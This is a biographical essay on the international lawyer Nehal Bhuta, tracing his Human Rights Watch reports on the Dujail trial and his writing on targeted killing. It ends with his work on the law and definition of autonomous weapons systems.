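# Nehal Bhuta: an international lawyer's path from Human Rights Watch to Edinburgh and autonomous weapons

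## Who is Nehal Bhuta, and how was he trained?

Nehal Bhuta is an Australian international lawyer who holds the Chair of Public International Law at the University of Edinburgh. He works on the law of armed conflict, international criminal law, human rights law and the history of legal and political thought. According to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta*, he also co-directs the university's Centre for International and Global Law. Before becoming an academic, he worked with Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses around the world, and with the International Center for Transitional Justice, which advises societies on how to deal with past atrocities.

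Bhuta co-edited *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy* (2016) and is a member of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Dutch government set up. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' profile *Nehal Bhuta* lists him as a Law and Jurisprudence for AI Fellow with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a research body of the UK Ministry of Defence. He will also lead Edinburgh's part in the work of the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life at Durham University, according to the centre's profile *Nehal Bhuta*. His publications deal much more with his other subjects (the state, social rights, religious freedom, and the trials of fallen governments) than with weapons.

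### The law he works in

Public international law binds states in their dealings with each other and, in part, with individuals. States make it through treaties and through common practices that they accept as legally required. No world government enforces it, so enforcement depends largely on the states themselves. This difficulty occupied Bhuta from his first years as a lawyer.

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. It governs how the parties to a war may fight, and it applies to every weapon, old or new. (Whether a state may go to war at all is a separate matter, which the UN Charter governs.) Three of its duties come up constantly in arguments about weapons:

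- **Distinction** is the duty to attack only military targets. An artillery crew may shell an enemy ammunition truck but not the bread van behind it.
- **Proportionality** rules out attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive to the military gain. A commander may not bring down an inhabited apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof, although the sniper is a lawful target.
- **Precautions** are the duties to take care in checking targets and sparing civilians. Officers who hear of rockets in a factory must check that the report still holds, and should strike at night if the workers go home in the evening and the delay costs them nothing.

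International criminal law allows courts to punish individuals for the gravest breaches of these rules, and for other atrocities such as genocide and crimes against humanity. Lawyers call this individual criminal responsibility, to distinguish it from the responsibility of a state. Bhuta and Hei (2003) point out in *International Justice for East Timor* that not every violation of the laws of war is a crime. A violation is a crime only if international law attaches criminal liability to it, which can depend on whether the war was between states or within one.

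An autonomous weapons system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, and the term covers very different machines. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, an interview with Bhuta in *Nature*, dates the first such systems to more than 80 years ago and cites the Mark 24 "Fido", a homing torpedo, as an early example. Engineers designed the early systems for narrow situations and programmed them to react to particular signals, such as a target's radio emissions. Over the past ten years, they have built weapons that use AI to navigate, identify and destroy targets with little or no human intervention. Bhuta has studied the legality and ethics of autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

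### Melbourne and New York

Bhuta studied arts and law at the University of Melbourne and graduated in 1999 with first-class honours in law. His *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to 2016, lists the Supreme Court Prize for the first-ranked student in his graduating class and two awards from 1994 in the history and philosophy of law. He published his first article, on police liability, that same year. In 2000 he won the world championship of the Philip C. Jessup competition in Washington, where student teams argue an invented dispute between states as if before the International Court of Justice. He was also named best speaker in the championship round.

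He then clerked for a year for Justice A. M. North of the Federal Court of Australia, and the two published a paper together on the role of judges in protecting refugees. After that he completed his articles, the supervised law-firm training through which Australian graduates qualified to practise, at Mallesons Stephen Jaques, a large commercial firm.

Bhuta went to the New School for Social Research in New York on a 2002 Fulbright award and switched from law to political science. He received his M.A. in 2004, and the school named him its outstanding M.A. graduate. He then returned to law at New York University, where he completed an LL.M. in international legal studies in 2005. The Carnegie Council lists him as a Hauser Global Scholar there for 2004–05. By then he had worked as a consultant on Iraq.

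| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | Law clerk to Justice A. M. North | Federal Court of Australia |
| 2001–2002 | Articled clerk | Mallesons Stephen Jaques |
| 2003–2004 | Consultant on Iraq | International Center for Transitional Justice, New York |
| 2005–2007 | Researcher | Human Rights Watch |
| 2007–2009 | Assistant Professor of Law | University of Toronto |
| 2009–2012 | Assistant Professor, International Affairs | New School for Social Research, New York |
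| 2012–2018 | Professor of Public International Law | European University Institute, Florence |
| 2018– | Chair of Public International Law | University of Edinburgh |

Edinburgh Law School (2018) announced Bhuta's arrival from Florence on 10 October 2018. Later that month he was due to attend an invitation-only workshop on the laws of war at West Point, the US military academy. He was to present a paper on proportionality written with his doctoral student Rebecca Mignot-Mahdavi, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta invited to participate in prestigious workshop* (2018).

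The Edinburgh chair is younger than its counterparts at Oxford and Cambridge. The university created it in late 1993, and Alan Boyle held it from 1994 until he retired in 2017. Bhuta searched the archives to find out why it came so late, and reported what he found in the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Nehal Bhuta's Inaugural Lecture*. One reason was that the professor who taught international law in 1929 protested against an endowment for a chair of international peace, worth about £3.5 million in today's money, and the university passed it over. The Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, has since elected Bhuta a Fellow, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Edinburgh Law School professors and alumna elected to Royal Society of Edinburgh*.

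### Writings before 2004

Bhuta graduated during the Pinochet case. British police had arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in London in 1998 at Spain's request. *American Diplomacy* (1999) called the case the first serious attempt anywhere to bring a former head of state to justice for offences allegedly committed in the country he had led. The case rested on universal jurisdiction, the principle that any state may try certain crimes, regardless of where they took place or the nationality of the offender or victim. Campaigners saw the case as an opportunity, and Human Rights Watch made the pursuit of international justice its "strategic direction" for 1999–2000 and began looking for similar cases.

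Bhuta published an article on the prosecution, "Justice Without Borders", in the *Melbourne University Law Review* in 1999. That year he and Margaret Popkin also wrote about the opposite case, in which a country decides not to prosecute its own former rulers. *Latin American Amnesties in Comparative Perspective* begins by explaining that international law had come to oblige states to punish serious human rights violations, while many new governments insisted that reconciliation required broad amnesties. Bhuta and Popkin found that El Salvador's amnesty had done the most to shut down efforts to address the past. In Argentina, Chile, Honduras, Guatemala and South Africa, citizens' groups and courts kept seeking the truth and redress for victims despite the amnesty laws.

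His fullest early account of what trials can do is *How Shall We Punish The Perpetrators?* (Bhuta, 2003), a review essay from his time at the New School. He opens with the jurist Georg Schwarzenberger, who argued in 1950 that international criminal law could not exist without a neutral and consistent means of enforcement. Bhuta replies that the prospects for enforcement were now better than at any time since 1945. He calls the Pinochet prosecution a "watershed" and credits it with weakening the culture of impunity in Chile and its neighbours and encouraging many domestic prosecutions there.

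He then lists the obstacles to a repetition. On paper, about 120 states gave their courts some form of universal jurisdiction, but the terms varied greatly. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland required the accused to be on their territory or the case to have some other link to them. Belgium and Spain would open an investigation without the accused present and request extradition, though even they preferred cases with a connection, such as a victim of their own nationality. A prosecution also needed independent judges, extradition treaties and a government willing to accept the diplomatic consequences.

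Bhuta was more sceptical still about the larger benefits that advocates promised, among them deterrence, an accurate historical record and a restored rule of law. He judged the evidence for these "far from persuasive", and warned that inflated promises had already left victims in Rwanda and East Timor disillusioned. He defended a narrower claim, that victims have a right to, and a need for, some form of justice and accountability, which would hold even if trials deterred nobody. The essay leaves open how much money and diplomatic effort a trial is worth when other needs compete for them.

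Bhuta had seen the problem first-hand in East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975. The population voted for independence in August 1999, and around the time of the poll militias acting with the Indonesian military killed at least 1,000 people and destroyed about 70% of the buildings. Two Timorese organisations, Yayasan HAK and Fokupers, wanted to know what could be done about the perpetrators, and Mallesons lent them Bhuta, its articled clerk. He divided the work with Amado Hei, a researcher at Yayasan HAK. Hei wrote on the victims and the existing courts, including a special court in Jakarta that had acquitted 11 of 18 officials. Bhuta wrote on the international routes: a tribunal like those for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, trials in third countries under universal jurisdiction, and extradition to East Timor's own courts.

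The report compares these routes without recommending one, because it was meant to help Timorese groups decide for themselves. Bhuta's part starts by classifying the conduct, since the classification affects which court could try it. The 1975 invasion was arguably aggression, but states had no accepted definition of that crime, so a defendant could argue that he had broken no existing law. Bhuta also considers how politics limited the possible trials. Far more violations took place between 1975 and 1999 than in 1999 itself, but foreign governments knew and cared mostly about the final year, which limited what could realistically be prosecuted.

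Before leaving Australia, he also wrote about war waged in the name of human rights. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without UN Security Council authorisation, and some lawyers defended the campaign by appealing to a new right of humanitarian intervention. *Paved with Good Intentions* (Bhuta, 2001), a review of a book by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, sides with Chesterman against those lawyers.

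The legal dispute is about Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans force "against the territorial integrity or political independence" of a state. Defenders of intervention argue that these words limit the ban, so it would not cover a war that seizes no territory and imposes no foreign rule. In response, Bhuta cites the drafting records, which show that the drafters added such phrases to close loopholes. The precedents also offer the defenders little support. India in East Pakistan, Vietnam in Cambodia and Tanzania in Uganda all justified their interventions as self-defence or the protection of their own nationals, and other states did not approve them as humanitarian.

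This position is hardest to defend when the Security Council fails to stop a genocide. Chesterman would keep intervention illegal but let other states refrain from penalising it in extreme circumstances. Bhuta accepts this but recognises that someone must define those circumstances, and he endorses four tests. The abuses must be severe and immediate and amount to genocide or crimes against humanity; the intervening states must have sincerely exhausted peaceful options; action through the UN must be impossible; and the force must be likely to protect the population, go no further than necessary and respect the laws of war. He doubts that the Kosovo campaign met three of the four. The tests do not specify who applies them, so a powerful state can still judge its own case, which is the danger Bhuta himself stresses. He also criticises human rights groups for celebrating the end of sovereignty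 too readily, including Human Rights Watch, which he would join four years later.

### Law joined to political theory

Bhuta opens his essay on humanitarian war, a legal argument about a treaty, with the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who in 1795 found it surprising that people still cited jurists to justify aggressive wars. He then turns to two of those jurists, both from the seventeenth century. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that states may punish rulers who violate the law of nature, even when those states have suffered no injury. Bhuta notes that this doctrine appeared as the Dutch were building an empire. Samuel Pufendorf, who lived among states at risk from stronger neighbours, rejected it, arguing that no nation can appoint itself judge of the others and that trying to do so produces two wars instead of one. Bhuta uses this history to ask whose interests a legal doctrine has served,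 a question readers cannot answer from the text of Article 2(4).

He wrote this before he enrolled at the New School, so he already had the habit when he began the degree. The range of his subjects changed afterwards. While still a student there, he published "A Global State of Exception? The United States and World Order" (2003) in *Constellations*, a journal of political theory. In his later work he returns repeatedly to what a state is and whether outsiders can build one, drawing on writers such as Carl Schmitt, Michael Oakeshott and again Grotius. He lectured on Grotius at University College London in March 2019 (Edinburgh Law School, 2019). The abstract of his Grotius lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast describes a state's constitution as a historical achievement that others should not readily disturb, and connects this to the difficulty of remaking states after collapse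 or foreign intervention. On his appointment, Edinburgh Law School described a related interest in how people turn local political order into a problem for experts to manage.

In his inaugural lecture, which he gave in 2023 after a long delay, Bhuta applies the same training to economic and social rights. Inequality has risen since the 1970s, even as human rights law flourished. Samuel Moyn of Yale has argued that social rights depended on the post-war welfare state and cannot rebuild it. Bhuta thinks the answer depends on how people used these rights in the past. If they used them to demand a different society, and not only to list what an existing welfare state supplied, the rights may still have that use. Neil Walker, who introduced the lecture, described Bhuta's histories as "also histories of the present".

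He holds editorial posts in both disciplines. He sits on the boards of the *European Journal of International Law*, the *Journal of International Criminal Justice* and *Constellations*, and is a founding editor of *Humanity*, an interdisciplinary journal on human rights and development. He also edits Oxford University Press's series in the History and Theory of International Law with Anthony Pagden and Benjamin Straumann, according to Abbey's listing for *Freedom of Religion, Secularism and Human Rights*. He has returned as a co-editor of EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, which he edited in its early days, according to the blog's post *Welcoming Nehal Bhuta as Editor*.

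## What did he do at Human Rights Watch?

Bhuta's work on Iraq began before he joined Human Rights Watch. In July and August 2003, a few months after the US-led invasion, he was one of the investigators who asked Iraqis what they wanted done about the crimes of Saddam Hussein's government. The International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ) ran the study with the Human Rights Center at Berkeley. *Iraqi Voices* (Pham, Vinck and colleagues, 2004) reported the results and lists Bhuta as the third of four authors.

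The researchers interviewed 38 "opinion leaders" and held group discussions with about 340 people from different backgrounds. The sample was not representative. According to Just World News' *Transitional justice and Iraq*, 20 of the 38 leaders came from the north and only six from the south, although far fewer people live in the north. The findings therefore show which views Iraqis were expressing, but not how common each view was.

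Support for trials was strong across regions and groups. Victims and their families often spoke of revenge, but participants wanted a public legal process so that the details of the crimes would come out. They blamed Hussein, his family and his closest followers most. Most distinguished the leaders of the ruling Ba'th Party from ordinary members, who had often joined to survive. Participants tended to accept an amnesty for lesser crimes. They also supported an official search for the truth about the past, though some Marsh Arabs and Chaldean Christians preferred to leave it alone.

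Participants strongly preferred that Iraqis run the trials. People in Baghdad and the south distrusted a process dominated by the United States, while Kurds and Turkmen in the north distrusted the United Nations. Iraqi judges and lawyers hoped that trials would restore the dignity of their profession. The interviews also showed that people knew almost nothing about how a trial under international criminal law would work, a difficulty Bhuta recalled in Human Rights Watch's *Judging Dujail*.

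The occupation authorities set up the Iraqi Special Tribunal, later renamed the Iraqi High Tribunal, in December 2003. The US government had opposed both an international court and a mixed court run by the UN. The tribunal's amended statute required the judges, the prosecutors and each defendant's principal lawyer to be Iraqi. Foreign experts could advise them, and nearly all the advisers came from an office of the US Embassy.

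### The Dujail trial

Bhuta was the Arthur Helton Fellow in Human Rights Watch's International Justice Program. Three of the four reports he lists from his years on the staff concern the Iraqi High Tribunal. The longest, *Judging Dujail* (November 2006), is a 97-page study of the tribunal's first case.

The case arose from an attempt to assassinate Hussein on 8 July 1982, when he visited the town of Dujail. Security forces then detained hundreds of men, women and children and tortured some of them. After a year the authorities sent about 400 into internal exile in southern Iraq and referred 148 men and boys to the Revolutionary Court, which sentenced them all to death in June 1984. As many as 46 of the 148 had already died in detention, and the government executed most of the others in 1985, though people usually describe the case as the killing of 148 people.

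Eight men stood trial from October 2005 to July 2006. Four had been powerful: Hussein, his intelligence chief and half-brother Barzan al-Tikriti, his vice-president Taha Yassin Ramadan, and 'Awwad al-Bandar, who had presided over the Revolutionary Court. The other four were party members from Dujail, among them a postal worker and a mechanic. Prosecutors charged all eight with crimes against humanity, which are acts such as murder and torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, with knowledge of the attack. On 5 November 2006 the tribunal sentenced Hussein, al-Tikriti and al-Bandar to death and Ramadan to life imprisonment. Three of the local men received 15 years, and the judges acquitted the mechanic at the prosecution's request.

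Human Rights Watch and the ICTJ were the only international human rights organisations that observed the trial regularly. They pooled their notes and, over ten months, covered almost every session. Human Rights Watch also read the dossier of evidence and held more than three dozen interviews with judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and administrators, whom Bhuta does not name because of the danger to them. A researcher based in the Middle East, rather than Bhuta, attended most of the trial. Bhuta spent four weeks in Iraq, according to a PBS profile.

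Much of what the monitors saw was political pressure. Members of parliament and the justice minister denounced the first presiding judge, Rizgar Amin, as weak, and he resigned in January 2006. His most senior colleague, Saeed al-Hammashi, should have replaced him, but the commission that removed Ba'th Party members from public posts demanded that he go. It dropped its case against him ten months later, when the trial was over. One judge complained that the government treated the court "like a factory". Judges who have watched a colleague lose his place for leniency have a reason to convict unrelated to the evidence. The turnover also meant that judges had to assess the honesty of witnesses they had not seen in person, because three of the original five judges left for good and illness often kept a fourth away.

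The prosecution repeatedly produced evidence too late for the defence to check whether it was genuine or find someone who could explain it. The tribunal's rules required disclosure 45 days before the trial, and the defence received about 900 pages in time, although roughly 30% of them were illegible. But on 1 March 2006 prosecutors introduced more than 40 new documents, including letters that were the most important evidence against three of the local men. They introduced more new documents on the last day of the defence case.

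Prosecutors also failed to hand over material that might have helped the defendants. Al-Bandar insisted that he had tried the 148 properly, over 16 days, and that the Revolutionary Court's file would prove it. The dossier contained four of the file's 361 pages. When his lawyers asked for the rest, the court suggested that al-Bandar should have kept a copy when he left his post in 1989. Shortly before the trial ended, a US official found the file among documents under the tribunal's control, but nobody produced it in open court.

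The judges also read 29 witness statements into the record without calling the witnesses. Another 29 prosecution witnesses and complainants testified in person, so defence lawyers could not question half of the witnesses against their clients. The lawyers had no earlier chance to question them either, because the investigative judge did not invite them when he took the statements. Courts use questioning to find out whether a witness saw an event or only heard about it, and whether he has a grudge. International standards do not require every witness to appear, but a conviction may not rest substantially on statements that the defence could never test. Some of the statements read into the record described what particular defendants had done.

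### Linking the leaders to the crime

The defects in procedure would have troubled any criminal lawyer. Bhuta's other main criticism is specific to international criminal law and concerns linkage evidence, the prosecutors' term for evidence connecting a government's leaders to crimes committed far below them. He accepts that the documents clearly established mass detention, torture and executions, but they contained little evidence of what each defendant knew and intended.

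The case against Hussein shows the problem. He referred the 148 to the Revolutionary Court on 27 May 1984, the court convicted them on 14 June, and he ratified the death sentences on 16 June. Bhuta agrees that this haste raises a real suspicion of murder under cover of law, but signing a referral is not in itself a crime. Prosecutors had to show that Hussein knew and intended that the referral would end in conviction and execution, for instance by proving that the Revolutionary Court regularly carried out the president's wishes. They offered no evidence of how the court worked, chose its judges or dealt with the president's office, although the government had long used special courts to carry out its policies.

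Bhuta contrasts this with the Altstötter case at Nuremberg, in which American prosecutors tried judges who had served the Nazi state. The prosecutors traced the collapse of judicial independence in Germany and showed that the defendants had taken instructions from Nazi leaders in specific cases.

The rest of the case had the same gap. Ramadan had commanded the Popular Army, a party militia that allegedly made arrests in Dujail, but prosecutors did not show who commanded its men there or who reported to him. Investigators did not even ask the local defendants what they had expected to happen to the people arrested. International courts do not presume that a commander knew of his subordinates' crimes. If judges convict without proof of that knowledge, they punish a man for the post he held. They also lose the chance to record how the government organised its violence, which was one of the reasons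 Iraqis had given in 2003 for wanting public trials.

Bhuta blames the defence as well as the court. Some defence lawyers made political speeches, boycotted sessions and never developed a coherent case, and four defence witnesses reportedly confessed to perjury. The lawyers were also in great danger, and gunmen murdered three of them during the trial. Bhuta attributes the trial's failings mainly to the tribunal's lack of expertise. Human Rights Watch called the verdict unsound, and he recommended that Iraq let people with experience of international trials serve beside Iraqis as judges, prosecutors and defence counsel.

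### Replies, and the written judgment

The Iraqi government told the BBC that the trial had been "just and fair", according to Truthdig's *Human Rights Watch: Hussein Trial 'Flawed and Unsound'*. The report was also open to the objection that it came out before the judges had published their reasons. Dworkin (2006) records in *Saddam Hussein's Death Sentence* that Human Rights Watch released *Judging Dujail* on 20 November 2006, two days before the tribunal issued its opinion.

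The early release does little to weaken the findings on procedure, since no written opinion could let a defendant question a witness after the trial had ended. It matters more for the findings on evidence, because the judges might still have explained how they connected the senior defendants to the killings. Michael Scharf, who directed an international law centre at Case Western Reserve University, thought the opinion answered many questions about fairness. In it, the judges ruled on the defence's pre-trial motions and made detailed findings of evidence. Dworkin observes that Scharf's comments left open whether the opinion had satisfactorily established Hussein's personal responsibility.

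The court's delay in giving its reasons also hurt the defendants. They had 30 days from the verdict to appeal, and by the time they could read the reasons, only 13 days were left. The Appeals Chamber upheld Hussein's conviction on 26 December, and the government hanged him four days later, while he was still on trial for genocide against the Kurds.

Human Rights Watch commissioned its own translation of the judgment, which was about 300 pages long in Arabic, and Bhuta analysed it in *The Poisoned Chalice* (2007). The title comes from Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, who warned that handing defendants a poisoned chalice meant putting it to "our own lips as well". Bhuta concluded that errors of fact and law cast serious doubt on every conviction. The judges had made critical findings about knowledge and intent with no evidence, or had gone far beyond the evidence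 they had. In places they seemed to rely on their own sense of "what every Iraqi knew". The Appeals Chamber corrected none of these errors in its 17-page decision. It also demanded a harsher sentence for Ramadan without giving reasons, and the trial judges then sentenced him to death.

Bhuta thought the written judgment did not make up for the trial's flaws. He returned to the trial and the appeal in *Fatal Errors*, an article for the *Journal of International Criminal Justice* (Bhuta, 2008).

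Other observers were less critical of the court, though some also faulted the verdict. *Was the Dujail Trial Fair?*, which came from the ICTJ's part of the monitoring, concludes that the trial was not fair and that much of the judgment depended on inference. But it credits the judges with attempting a new standard of justice at great personal risk, and rates the trial above other Iraqi trials, past and current. Human Rights Watch had itself found that ordinary Iraqi courts dealt with serious crimes summarily. The paper's assessment differs from Bhuta's mainly in the standard of comparison. Bhuta used international standards because the charges came from international law and because he wanted a record that could withstand later denial.

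Dworkin thought in hindsight that the trial took place at the wrong time and in the wrong place, but he also asked what right outsiders would have had to override Iraqi leaders who insisted on holding it. *Iraqi Voices* had found that the people it covered also preferred Iraqi control of the trial. Bhuta's proposal for a mixed bench would have given them part of what they wanted, but it would not have removed the political pressure, since ministers could still have attacked the Iraqi judges and driven them out.

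### Universal jurisdiction, Khadr and India

The Dujail reports examine who can be held responsible for a crime and on what evidence. Much of Bhuta's other work for the organisation can be read as continuing to address who can be held responsible, although this is an interpretation, not his own description. In *Universal Jurisdiction in Europe* (June 2006), he returned to a subject he had written about as a student, trials in one country for atrocities committed in another. Such trials matter most when the courts of the country where the atrocities took place cannot or will not act.

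Bhuta continued to write for Human Rights Watch after he left for the University of Toronto. He wrote two briefs for the organisation in Supreme Court of Canada litigation involving Omar Khadr, a Canadian whom US forces captured in Afghanistan at the age of 15 and held at Guantánamo Bay. His curriculum vitae dates the briefs to November 2008 and November 2010. Human Rights Watch took part as *amicus curiae*, a non-party that offers the court legal argument. The briefs concerned whether Canada's human rights obligations extend to what its officials do abroad. In 2008 he also wrote submissions on intelligence sharing for a Canadian inquiry into officials' conduct towards three men.

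*Back to the Future* (July 2010), the last Human Rights Watch report on Bhuta's list, is about India's new counter-terrorism laws. It fits the pattern less well because it deals with the powers a government takes against suspects rather than the trial of former rulers.

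## How did he come to work on autonomous weapons?

While Bhuta was writing for Human Rights Watch about the powers governments take against suspects, he was also publishing on the most extreme of those powers, targeted killing, in which a state deliberately kills a chosen individual who is not in its custody, often by drone. His chapter *States of Exception* (Bhuta, 2008) appeared in a volume that Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, edited with Euan MacDonald. The volume belongs to a series from the Academy of European Law in Florence, which Bhuta later co-directed.

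The chapter's subtitle is *Regulating Targeted Killing in a "Global Civil War"*. The terms "state of exception" and "global civil war" are both associated with Carl Schmitt, the German jurist whom Bhuta also discusses in his work on the state. In a state of exception, a ruler suspends ordinary law to save the political order. In a global civil war, the fighting has no fixed front, and each side treats the other as a criminal instead of a lawful enemy.

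Targeted killing raises both problems because the law of peace and the law of war set very different rules for it. Police may kill a suspect only when they have no other way to protect life, but soldiers may kill an enemy fighter without first trying to arrest him. A government that treats a suspect abroad as an enemy fighter therefore gains a much wider power to kill him, so it matters a great deal who decides that a war exists and where it extends.

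In the same years Bhuta criticised people who treat political order as a technical matter, in "State-Building, Democratization and Politics as Technology" (*Constellations*, 2008). "Politics as technology" describes the belief that outside experts can design and install institutions in a collapsed or occupied country. Bhuta's later lecture on Grotius, which treats a constitution as a historical achievement, explains why he doubts this.

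He then turned to indexes of state failure. In his curriculum vitae, Bhuta lists a report on them for the Rockefeller Foundation in 2010 and book chapters in 2012 and 2015. The makers of such an index score each country on indicators such as political violence and public services, then rank the countries by their combined scores. The 2012 chapter's subtitle includes the phrase "the calculability of political order".

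An invented case shows why the calculation can be criticized. Country A scores 9 out of 10 for violence and 3 for failing services, and country B scores 3 and 9. With equal weights, both countries average 6. If the makers count violence twice, A rises to 7 and B falls to 5. Nothing has changed in either country, but an official who sees only the ranking will think A is closer to collapse.

### From drones to autonomy

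Bhuta brought both interests to the European University Institute in 2012. On 22 February 2013 he convened and chaired a seminar there on drones and targeted killing. Academics, European legal advisers, counter-terrorism officials and UN special rapporteurs attended. Seven of the academics wrote memoranda for *Targeted Killing, Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and EU Policy* (Bhuta, Kreß and colleagues, 2013). Bhuta's contribution was a two-page foreword.

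Bhuta begins with what outsiders knew about the American strikes. By a conservative estimate, the United States had killed more than 3,000 people in over 400 strikes since 2001, mostly in Pakistan. The US government maintained that almost none were civilians, while another count put the civilian dead at about 900 by late 2012. He concludes from the documented cases that the factual basis for choosing targets "may be highly flawed", and that secrecy about the facts makes it harder to judge whether a strike was legal.

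He then sets out the American legal argument, which starts from the claim that the United States is in an armed conflict with "Al-Qaeda and associated forces". On this view, the conflict gives it a continuing right of self-defence with no inherent geographical limit, so it may strike in any country that is unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. It may also strike to prevent an imminent attack, and officials can treat an attack as imminent without clear evidence of a specific plot if they are not confident that none is about to occur.

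Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, had defended similar principles, arguing that legal doctrine had fallen behind the threats states face. Bhuta accepted that the dispute was about what the legal limits should be as well as whether particular strikes had exceeded them. He therefore thought all states should help set those limits, including European governments, which had been largely silent.

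Claus Kreß, a professor of international law at Cologne, proposed a narrower rule in his memorandum. He accepted that a state may defend itself against an armed group, but only on the territory from which the group's attack came. The mere presence of the group's members in a third country would not justify a strike there. Kreß thus took the threat from armed groups seriously without accepting the whole American position.

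People pilot the drones in these debates remotely, and Bhuta's foreword does not mention autonomous weapons. But on 6 March 2013, twelve days after the seminar, he convened a workshop on autonomous weapons. That month he and Hin-Yan Liu also published a policy brief on drones, *Targeted killing, unmanned aerial vehicles and EU policy* (Bhuta and Liu, 2013). Grants followed from the Thyssen Foundation, a German research funder, in 2013 and from the institute's own research council in 2014. They paid for a conference in Florence on 24 and 25 April 2014, less than three weeks before states held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

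Bhuta does not give his reasons for taking up autonomous weapons in the foreword or the curriculum vitae, so the link with drones is an inference from this sequence and from the people involved. Kreß and Liu co-edited the 2016 book on autonomous weapons with him. Christof Heyns and Eyal Benvenisti, who had also written drone memoranda, contributed chapters. Heyns was by then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an office that also dealt with both subjects. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015) records that the rapporteur called for a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons in 2013. Bhuta kept working on drones after he took up autonomy, and he lectured on targeted killing at a defence college in Rome in December 2013.

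### The Geneva meeting of 2015

In April 2015 Bhuta was an invited expert at the second meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Representatives of 90 countries attended, though they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (Reaching Critical Will, 2015) lists four other contributors to his forthcoming book among the speakers.

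Bhuta spoke on the afternoon of 14 April, in a session on the characteristics of autonomous weapons. The panel considered "meaningful human control" over decisions to target and attack, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Second multilateral meeting opens* (2015). Human Rights Watch, Bhuta's former employer, co-founded the campaign, a coalition that seeks a ban on these weapons. The campaign believes that requiring meaningful human control would have the same result as a ban.

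The states that replied to the panel disagreed about what the phrase meant. France found it too vague and suggested looking at how predictable a weapon is. Switzerland regarded such control as an ethical rather than a legal matter, and India said its doubts had deepened since the previous year.

They also disagreed about whether the weapons existed. The United Kingdom said that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". It listed ten questions that targeting staff ask before an attack, and argued that even the technology envisaged for the future could not answer them. Earlier that day, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had told the meeting that "we already have weapons that can select targets without human intervention". The two statements are compatible if the British meant a machine that can do everything a targeting officer does and the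 think tank meant one that can pick out a target.

Two weeks later Bhuta lectured in Singapore on "Uncertainty and Autonomy". He used almost the same title for his chapter in the book.

### Preventive killing

Between the Geneva meeting and the book, he wrote about drones again. On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the armed group ISIL, in Raqqa, Syria. Ruhul Amin, another Briton, died in the same strike. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that Khan had been planning and directing attacks on the United Kingdom. Bhuta examined Cameron's statement on 17 September in *On Preventive Killing*, a post for EJIL: Talk!

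He thought the government could have justified the strike without changing the law much. Britain was already helping Iraq defend itself against ISIL, and Syria had lost control of Raqqa, so British forces could attack ISIL fighters there whether or not they threatened Britain. Cameron had a domestic reason to claim more than this. Parliament had authorised strikes only in Iraq, and he had reserved a right to act in Syria without its approval if a critical British interest was at stake.

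But Cameron's claim of British self-defence had much larger consequences. International lawyers usually ask whether a particular attack is imminent. Cameron himself said the security services had already foiled several of Khan's plots, so killing him was not the only way to stop them. Bhuta concludes that the strike was "necessary" only in that it would prevent Khan from trying again. Imminence had become a quality of a person, which officials assessed by using his past conduct to estimate how likely he was to plan another attack.

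Outsiders can hardly check such an estimate, because it relies on secret intelligence about planned attacks and perhaps attacks that someone only hoped for. Bhuta also objects that the UN Charter permits defensive force on the assumption that states can still settle the underlying dispute. A government that kills an individual to prevent future attacks has no dispute to settle with him. At least 500 Britons were thought to have fought with ISIL since 2014, so the same justification for killing could cover many more people.

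Jack McDonald, commenting under the post, doubted that Cameron's words showed that no plot was under way. He imagined one organiser directing five attackers who don't know each other. Even from far away, the organiser would remain essential while the attackers prepared. The objection is fair, since Bhuta himself calls the statement ambiguous, but it also supports Bhuta's complaint that nobody outside the government could tell which description fitted Khan.

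Bernstorff (2016) cites Bhuta as seeing a "sea change" in British policy, and notes that other government statements were more careful than Cameron's and relied on the defence of Iraq. But Bhuta had used the phrase only for the broader justification.

### The book and its argument about definition

In 2016, Cambridge University Press published *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy*, in which Bhuta, Beck and colleagues collected 15 chapters by roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and sociologists of science. The chapters cover the meaning of autonomy, human dignity, risk management and who is responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. The contributors disagree sharply. Geoffrey Corn writes about managing the "inevitability" of taking people out of the decision, while Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that the weapons are unlawful.

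Bhuta wrote his chapter, *Autonomy and uncertainty* (2016), with Stavros Pantazopoulos, one of his doctoral students in Florence. The chapter begins with the lack of a shared definition. At a recent CCW meeting, military experts, computer scientists and humanitarian lawyers had used substantially different ones. The choice of definition affects what states would regulate, and governments choose definitions with a possible ban in mind.

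Bhuta and Pantazopoulos then consider a popular definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, track and fire on a target without human intervention while complying with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. They call this machine "a fantastic ideal type". Anyone who accepts the definition assumes that the weapon meets the main legal duties. The only remaining objection is that letting even a machine that complies with the law kill a person offends human dignity. They expect states, ethicists and lawyers to disagree reasonably about that.

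This effect had appeared at the Geneva meeting, where Greece's delegates asked what legal basis a prohibition would have if autonomous weapons could fully comply with humanitarian law. They could think only of the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and they doubted it was enough.

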